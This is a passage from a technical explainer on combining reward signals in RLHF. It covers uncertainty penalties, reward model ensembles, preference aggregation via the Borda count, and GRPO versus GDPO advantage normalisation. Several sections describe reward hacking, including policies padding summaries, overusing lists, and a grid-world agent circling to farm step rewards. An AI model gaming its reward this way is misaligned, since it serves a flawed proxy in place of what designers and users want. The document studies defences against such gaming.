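|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | Contested |
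| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −0.08 | Unanimous |
| 10% quantile | −2 | Unanimous |
| 25% quantile | 2 | Contested |
| CVaR, worst 25% | −1.2 | Unanimous |
| Minimum | −2 | Unanimous |

The quantile jumps from −2 to 2 as its level passes 20%, and it doesn't depend on how bad the scores below it are. If the two low scores were −200, the 25% quantile would still be 2. CVaR averages the worst scores, so it reflects how low they are and changes gradually with the level. The worst 25% of ten scores is two and a half scores, here both −2s and one 2 counted at half weight, which average −1.2. The contested response ranks higher only if CVaR covers more than the worst 80% of scores.

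The variance penalty has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. With a coefficient of 0.05, the contested response beats the unanimous one by 1.07 to 1, but after doubling it loses by 1.89 to 2. Second, like the earlier penalty on the variance of returns, it can lower the effective reward when a score improves. With a coefficient of 0.5, if one model raised its score for the unanimous response from 1 to 6, the effective reward would fall from 1 to 0.38.

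### A penalty derived from an adversary

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They imagine an adversary who replaces the reward distribution $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the average reward as low as possible. The adversary pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two, so large changes are expensive. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

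$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

This is the KL-regularised objective from the first section with the reward's sign reversed, so the same proof shows that the adversary's best choice is

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The lowest total is $-\beta\log C$, which gives

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

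For the contested response at $\beta=1$, the adversary raises the probability of a −2 from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average reward to −1.73. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 gives a total of −0.46.

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for departing from $p$ increases, so the adversary stays closer to $p$ and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score. With $K$ equally weighted scores, $\tilde r$ lies between the lowest score and $\beta\log K$ above it, so it approaches the minimum.

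If $p$ is a normal distribution, $\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and the effective reward is exactly

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is a variance penalty with a coefficient of $1/(2\beta)$. The contested response's scores are far from normal, so the Gaussian formula gives poor results for it unless $\beta$ is large.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Gaussian formula |
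|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

(The variance here divides by ten. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine, which would make the last two Gaussian values −0.22 and −4.49.)

Under the exact formula, the unanimous response ranks higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 7.1. At $\beta=1$, the Gaussian formula gives too high a value because the variance doesn't reflect that the unusual scores are all low. At $\beta=0.25$, it gives −3.92, although no model scored the response below −2.

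Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when $\beta$ is small. But the variance is hard to estimate from a few models: with five, the typical relative error is about 71%. An easy safeguard would be to keep the result from falling below the lowest score. For distributions with rare but extreme values, Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR, because the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ can be unstable.

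### When uncertainty raises the reward

The Bayesian reading of the KL-regularised optimum treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence in favour of a response. If the reward is uncertain, the natural step is to average this evidence over its possible values, which gives an optimistic effective reward:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

For a normal distribution this is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty now adds as much as it subtracted before. The contested response gets 1.78 at $\beta=1$.

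The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. If one model scores a response 2 and another scores it −2, the corresponding factors at $\beta=1$ are 7.39 and 0.14. The three rules average these factors in different ways.

| Effective reward | Average of the ten factors | Contested response | Unanimous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Arithmetic mean | 5.94 | 2.72 |
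| Mean | Geometric mean | 3.32 | 2.72 |
| Pessimistic | Harmonic mean | 0.63 | 2.72 |

Optimism can encourage a policy to try responses that might be excellent, and some researchers use reward uncertainty to train policies to give varied answers. But optimism is a poor defense against *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to exploit a reward model's errors, because it gives extra reward to responses where the reward model's predictions are least certain.

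If $p$ correctly describes what is known about the true reward, a policy's expected true reward depends only on the means, so maximizing it justifies neither a bonus nor a penalty. A designer may still add a penalty because they dislike risk, or because they expect $p$ to be wrong on the responses the policy learns to produce, as happens in reward hacking.

### What ensembles of reward models prevent

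In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty as ways to combine the rewards from an ensemble of five models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In place of human judgement, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training data for these much smaller models and later to score the policies. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

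One test used *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to reward hacking, but taking the minimum or using the variance penalty prevented it. In PPO training, these two rules also needed a KL penalty to prevent hacking, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

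For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the policy's KL coefficient, but acknowledge that the two need not be equal. At a KL coefficient of 0.01, the Gaussian formula would multiply the variance by 50. Coste and colleagues found that a multiplier of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. The two figures come from different algorithms, so they don't refute the formula, but they suggest that designers should still tune the penalty.

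Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached less favourable conclusions using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed about the responses that training produced, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. The following figures give the share of cases in a best-of-n test on summaries where another reward model rated the selected summary above the original policy's.

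| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues' ensembles needed less because every member started from the same pretrained model. The choice of ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining its rewards. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum did worse overall, though it slightly outperformed the mean with the smaller reward models on summaries.

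The minimum is also sensitive to the arbitrary constant in each Bradley-Terry model's scores. If one model's scores for a prompt are all far below the others', the minimum may be that model's score, so the other models have no effect. The mean avoids this problem because the constant shifts every response's mean score equally. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the problem by centring the scores, as *RewardUQ* does.

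Even the more varied ensembles allowed reward hacking. Lists appeared in about 8% of the responses in the original helpfulness data, but in about half of the policy's answers after training. After training for quality, summaries were twice as long and copied more of the source. After training for factual accuracy, they were shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. If all ten models give a faulty response a 2, every rule in the first table returns 2.

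*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of reward models $n$ grows, a policy trained on their mean approaches the policy that the average model would produce, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Going from five models to 20 therefore roughly halves the effect of their independent mistakes. Mistakes that all the models share are part of the average model, so they remain.

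Reward errors are more harmful when the KL penalty is weak (small $\beta$). Overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight in the optimal policy by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 55 at $\beta=0.25$. The guarantee for ensembles weakens in the same way. If rewards lie between −2 and 2 and $\beta=0.25$, the constant in the error bound can reach 35 million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

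An ensemble needs less memory and compute if its members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one network that had three output layers. Policies trained with either reached similar quality, as judged by a larger reward model. But the three output layers use the same features, so mistakes in those features affect all three.

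### Penalties from a single reward model

A distributional reward model provides a spread without an ensemble. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, describe such a model, PURM, which learns a normal distribution for each response from ordinary comparisons. Since the scale of the standard deviation is arbitrary, PURM measures uncertainty by how much distributions overlap. For two responses the overlap is

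$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. The uncertainty $u$ of a response is its average overlap with up to 10,000 earlier responses, and its effective reward is $\mu-\lambda u$.

Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the overlap unchanged, which solves the problem of scale. But the overlap also depends on the mean. Suppose the other responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while a response with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.14. The higher-scoring response therefore gets a smaller penalty, even though an unusually high score is a typical sign of hacking. Raising its standard deviation to 4 increases the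 overlap to 0.54, so the penalty responds to uncertainty about high-scoring responses, but it is still smaller than the penalty on an average response.

In the experiments, PURM guided the PPO training of a language model with 3 billion parameters. A second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, served as the true reward. With a standard Bradley-Terry model, the true reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, it began to fall after about 3,000 steps, from a higher peak. When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was 0, PURM did only slightly better than the standard model, and when it was 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Since both reward models learned from similar data, the second one may have missed some of the hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found more hacking when they switched to a judge that hadn't learned from the preference data.

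A penalty also requires *calibration*, meaning that the predicted spread matches the actual errors. If the predicted standard deviation is twice the true one, the variance penalty is four times as large as it should be. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference labels make calibration harder, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one get the same label. They suggest collecting the annotators' confidence and using a loss that favors accurate probabilities.

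*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents UARM, a reward model that predicts quantiles of the rating for each response and uses the median as the reward. The paper calibrates UARM with *conformal prediction*, which finds how wide the intervals between quantiles must be to contain a chosen share (90% in the experiments) of ratings held out from training. The width of the interval for a new response indicates how uncertain its reward is.

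UARM leaves the reward unchanged and uses this width to modify the GRPO advantage. It converts the width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each response. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real differences in quality. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{s}.$$

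The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable reward and close to 0 for a very noisy one. The published conversion from interval width to variance appears to use the full width, but the correct conversion for a normal distribution uses half the width. This error would make the noise variance four times too large.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and a long, repetitive one gets 20. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 1 for the others, UARM's formula reduces the bad answer's advantage to about +0.40, but it also lowers the good answer's to −0.22. This is because the formula still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the bad answer has inflated. Without the bad answer, the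 mean is 5.3, so a baseline that gave unreliable rewards less weight would make the good answer's advantage positive.

Pan and colleagues' experiments measure only how well UARM predicts ratings, although they claim in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking. On the half of the responses where it was most certain, UARM predicted ratings more accurately than every alternative in the comparison, on all three datasets. On HelpSteer, for example, it explained 54.3% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues leave training policies to future work. They also acknowledge that calibration may fail when responses differ greatly from the held-out data, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such responses.

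### Penalising disagreement among people

The same formulas apply if the ten scores come from people instead of models. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the pessimistic effective reward to choose among a fixed set of candidate responses, without retraining the policy. (Its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means more caution.) The version that did best with human raters, DARC-$\epsilon$, finds every candidate whose effective reward is within $\epsilon$ of the highest, then picks the one with the smallest standard deviation.

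Zou and colleagues had several people rate each candidate response, and used separate groups of raters for choosing responses and for evaluating them. The baseline picked the candidate with the highest estimated mean.

| Prompts | Method | Mean rating | Standard deviation among raters | Mean for the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Baseline | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | DARC-$\epsilon$ | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
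| 20% with most disagreement | Baseline | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| 20% with most disagreement | DARC-$\epsilon$ | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The higher mean rating is surprising for a cautious rule. If the baseline's estimates of the means were exact, no other rule could achieve a higher average. Some of the gain must therefore come from avoiding candidates whose means the baseline overestimated, which is a benefit of handling uncertainty about the means better. The last column covers the worst prompts, not the least satisfied raters, so it doesn't show whether DARC protects people with minority views.

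Zou and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a penalty. The first is that a mean estimated from a few ratings is unreliable. The error is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so for the contested response it is about 0.51 with ten raters and 0.05 with a thousand. The second is aversion to the spread itself. At $\beta=1$ the Gaussian formula subtracts 1.28 from the contested response's mean, however many people rate it.

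Choosing a lasting penalty of this kind means deciding how much each person's opinion counts. The adversary's distribution $Q^*$ gives these weights. At $\beta=1$, the two people who dislike the contested response have 93% of the influence on its effective reward, and the eight who like it have 7%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the least satisfied person alone determines the effective reward. This weighting may be right if the two object because the response would harm them. If they only dislike its humour, the penalty trains the policy to give everyone the blander response, although eight out of ten prefer the other. A policy that knew who was asking could give each person the response they prefer.

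Reward models often mix the two kinds of spread. PURM's uncertainty was highest when Sun and colleagues reversed about half of the training labels, which imitates an evenly divided population. It also rose by 48–110% on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text. The penalty treats both increases alike. DARC's automated version has a similar problem. It replaces human ratings with a reward model's scores for reworded copies of a response, and these scores may vary partly because the model is unreliable. Their spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for the average score and length.

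A designer can separate disagreement among people from the models' uncertainty by training an ensemble in which each model predicts the whole distribution of people's ratings. If the models all predict that eight people in ten will like a response, they agree on its mean rating, and a penalty on differences between their means leaves the response's reward at 1.2. If they predict different proportions, the penalty applies, and more data would reduce it. The designer can then decide separately how much weight to give the two people who object, using a welfare function like those used for vector rewards.

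## What information the conversion discards

Every rule for converting a reward to a scalar gives some different rewards the same score, so training treats them alike. With a weight of 0.5 on each of two objectives, (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8) all score 5, as does every other point on the line through them. With three equally weighted objectives, the rewards that score 5 form a plane. A weighted sum of $d$ components keeps one dimension of the reward and discards the other $d-1$. Smooth non-linear functions usually discard as many, but the rewards that share a score lie on curves or curved surfaces.

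Reducing a reward distribution to its mean makes it indistinguishable from any other distribution with the same mean. In the crowd-preference model of Li and colleagues, a response scores 0.5 if everyone calls it neutral and harmless, but also if 87.5% of people call it helpful and harmless (a reward of 1) and the other 12.5% call it unhelpful and harmful (a reward of −3).

### Counting the bits

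Information theory measures this kind of loss in bits. Learning a result whose possible values have probabilities $p_i$ provides $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ bits on average, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If a program has an even chance of passing each of five independent tests, learning all five results provides 5 bits.

| Feedback | Possible values | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| The result of each test | 32 | 5 bits |
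| The number of tests passed | 6 | 2.20 bits |
| Whether all five passed | 2 | 0.20 bits |

Ten patterns of results give a total of 3. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 31 of the 32 patterns give a reward of 0, so the reward is nearly always the same and carries little information. The reward becomes more informative as the policy improves. If each test had an 87% chance of passing, the program would pass all five about half the time, and the all-or-nothing reward would carry 1 of the 2.78 bits in the separate results.

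One number could, in principle, preserve all 5 bits, because weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give each pattern of results a different total. But a policy gradient only multiplies by the total and doesn't decode it, so these weights would make the last test count 16 times as much as the first.

The missing bits are feedback about what to fix, not information about what the designer wants. If the designer wants programs that pass every test, the all-or-nothing reward expresses that goal completely, even at 0.20 bits per attempt. A weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness can distinguish finely between responses and still misrepresent what the designer wants. Its weights may trade one quality for the other at a rate nobody would accept, and generating more responses won't correct them.

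### When a scalar is enough

If a utility function is correct, known to the designer and will never change, the discarded components can't change which outcome is best. Two outcomes with the same utility are equally good by definition, as are two gambles with the same expected utility, so the designer can choose between them without knowing how they differ. For example, a mining company that knows the price of each mineral can pick the most profitable site from the profits alone. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey that favours deriving solutions from the user's utility, accepts that scalarising in advance is possible in principle when the exact utility function is available before learning.

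This is the strongest defence of scalar rewards, and it is valid when all three conditions hold. But it concerns only which outcome is best, not how quickly training finds that outcome or whether anyone can explain the result.

Uncertainty about the weights matters only if the designer can learn more about them later. Suppose policies A, B and C have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and the correct weights are equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). On average, A and B are each worth 5 and C is worth 6. The average weights, (0.5, 0.5), give the same values because a weighted sum is linear in its weights. A designer who must commit to a policy now can therefore train on a scalar reward with the average weights and choose C. If the designer will learn the correct weights before deployment, they should keep both A and B available, since one of them will be worth 9.

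Engineers often guess the weights. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers write a scalar reward, look at the trained policy, and repeatedly adjust the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. Acceptable behaviour can be far from the best available. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first got acceptable results from one scalar reward, but the second compared several utility functions and found that some of them produced better policies.

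**Changing weights.** The 2019 survey gives the example of goods whose market prices change before learning is complete. If the system stored only scalars, its past experience is hard to reuse. With equal weights of 0.5, it stores rewards of (8, 2) and (2, 8) both as 5. If the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards should become 6.8 and 3.2, but the system can't recover these values from the two stored 5s.

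In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote reward functions for DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must use a key to open a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, earning a high total reward while succeeding in only about 5% of episodes. The total alone didn't reveal the flaw, but comparing it with the success rate did. The system then warned the language model about the flaw before the next revision. Keeping the reward components separate makes such a flaw easier to find, but an agent trained on their sum will still exploit it.

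Reducing rewards to a single number makes an agent's decisions harder to audit. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase. An agent with a scalar value function can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent with separate estimates could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The robot's owner could then check whether the estimate was wrong or the robot gave too much weight to hitting the dog.

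Vamplew and colleagues add that such an agent, if it also tracks its uncertainty, could recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and refer it to a person. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory. For a language model that receives one reward vector per response, however, auditing past scores requires only a log of the components, and training can still use their sum.

### Learning speed

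Even a correct scalar can slow learning. *STRIDE* (2026), which trains language models with written feedback, points out that two solutions with quite different logical errors can get the same score, which doesn't show where or why either went wrong.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, tested how useful the discarded feedback is. In their method, SDPO, a model writes a program and the environment returns text, such as a division-by-zero error with its line number. With this feedback added to the prompt, the same model recalculates the probability of each token in its program. A token gets a positive advantage if it has become more likely and a negative one if it has become less likely. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in a response the same advantage.

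On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. The extra information from the environment may not explain the whole difference, because SDPO also beat GRPO, 70.2% to 66.6%, on science and tool-use tasks with only scalar rewards. On those tasks, SDPO used the model's successful attempts at a question as feedback on its failed ones. GRPO also learned from sampled attempts, so this smaller gain probably came from assigning credit to individual tokens.

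### What pooled comparisons leave out

Preference data can lose information before there is a vector or distribution to convert. Suppose people compare two responses, A and B, and always choose the one they value more.

| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1.0 | B |
| Everyone | Mean 0.60 | Mean 0.94 | A, by 60 to 40 |

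A Bradley-Terry model trained on the pooled choices scores A higher than B by $\log(60/40)=0.41$, although B has a much higher mean. Optimisation then magnifies the error. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal KL-regularised policy chooses A 98% of the time.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. If the majority valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the minority valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, people would still choose A by 60 to 40. The means would be 0.96 for A and 0.40 for B, so the same data fit a population for which A is clearly better.

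Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing variable *hidden context*. It is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or understanding of the instructions. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly harms those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

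### The Borda count

They also identify the ranking that a Bradley-Terry model learns instead. It is the *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. The Borda count of response $y$ is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative $z$ from the dataset. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero, which requires

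$$\mathbb E_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

The Borda count and the mean often rank responses the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. The two rankings can differ when hidden context affects some responses much more than others, as it does for advice about grants.

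*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. People can also manipulate the result. If the two red supporters actually preferred blue to green and said so, blue would win by 8 to 7, so they would gain by falsely ranking green above blue.

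The choice of responses to compare therefore affects what the model learns. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of its examples, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

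The Borda count can also overrate or underrate a compromise. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest mean reward but, by a narrow margin, the highest Borda count. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs the opposite case, in which the option with the highest total utility never ranks first on any query and loses to one with more first places. Both errors arise because rankings don't record how much better one option is than another.

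### How large the loss can be

People's mistakes can partly reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another, which their rankings omit, because people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose each person in the 60–40 example chooses A with probability $\sigma(c\,(u_A-u_B))$, where $c$ measures how consistently people choose what they value more. At $c=10$, members of the majority choose A only 73% of the time and members of the minority almost never do, so B wins by 56 to 44. At $c=20$, the majority chooses A more consistently, and A wins by 53 to 47.

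Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model to calculate how bad the loss can be. They define *distortion* as the highest achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac c2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}},$$

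which is 1.08 at $c=1$ and 5.0 at $c=10$. Without a KL constraint, standard RLHF has at least about twice this distortion when $c$ is large. With one, its distortion can grow exponentially with $c$. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lower bound in both settings. It doesn't fit a scalar reward, but looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. These figures describe the least favourable populations, and a typical population may lose much less.

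### Recovering some of the context

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of utilities for each response. They tested it on data in which annotators judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half, but the reward model's input did not indicate which criterion applied. They measured how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

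| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, scored by its 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the experiment, predicting a distribution helped only when the score was the distribution's low end. The experiment did not train a policy on these rewards. Where a dataset records which question each annotator answered, designers can avoid this loss of information by training a separate reward model for each objective.

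Other remedies collect more information from each person. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for ternary preferences instead of binary ones. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in a population and what each type wants.

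A system can also keep track of who is asking. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to policies that use a user's group memberships, even if the groups overlap. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and evaluating on held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The improvement depends on the groups predicting preferences. If they don't, the worst-case bound stays the same. In the 60–40 example, a policy that used each person's group could give everyone their favourite response, for a mean utility of 1.0, compared with 0.94 for giving everyone B.

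## Training language models on several rewards at once

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually add them up and give the total to GRPO, which normalises it within each group of responses. Adding the rewards discards information about which ones each response earned, and dividing by the standard deviation during normalisation also discards how far apart the totals were.

### Normalising before or after the sum

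*GDPO*, which researchers at NVIDIA published in January 2026, shows how GRPO can discard the size of the gap between responses' total rewards. Its example has two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. In a group of two, GRPO gives the response with the higher total an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap. If one response earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

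The paper's method, which has the same name, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)} .$$

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(The paper gives ±0.71 and ±1.41 because it divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation.) GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge. GDPO normalises the separate rewards in the same way as MO-GRPO, described earlier.

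Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate the third row from the first two, giving advantages of ±1 in the third row and ±0.5 in the others. According to the paper, this adds few distinct advantage values in larger groups, whereas GDPO adds many. But having more distinct values doesn't show that the differences between them are useful.

The paper also says that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three example responses that each have a total reward of 1, but with equal weights the advantages are zero.

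| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First reward, normalised | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Second reward, normalised | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| GDPO advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same thing happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a constant total, because one must rise by as much as the other falls. Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation, and a third reward can also prevent it.

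GDPO separates some responses with equal total rewards. Suppose only the first of four responses earns reward A, and only the second and third earn reward B. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.58. GDPO gives +0.73 to the first and +0.42 to the other two, because reward A is rarer in the group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO's advantage depends on a response's rewards only through their weighted sum, while an advantage built from separately normalised rewards generally doesn't.

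Within each group, however, GDPO still ranks responses by a weighted sum. Its weights are $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ in that group, so they change from prompt to prompt. If the designer values the two rewards equally, the three successful responses above are equally good, and GDPO adds a preference for the reward that fewer responses earned. That preference might speed up learning by directing it towards what the model can't yet do reliably, but only experiments can show whether it does.

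### GDPO's own experiments

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four responses per prompt. One reward was 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the correct format. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool calls matched the correct ones. The results are averages over five training runs.

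| Model | Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The ranges of the rewards may explain the 0%. When all four responses in a group make equally good tool calls and only one has the right format, GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises that response's advantage from 0.75 to 1.73. Without the division, advantages can reach 4.5 in groups whose responses differ in correctness, so those groups influence the policy far more than groups whose responses differ only in format.

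The second experiment used about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each. One reward was 1 if the answer was correct, and the other was 1 if the response was at most 4,000 tokens long. The differences were largest on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The table gives accuracy, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
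|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

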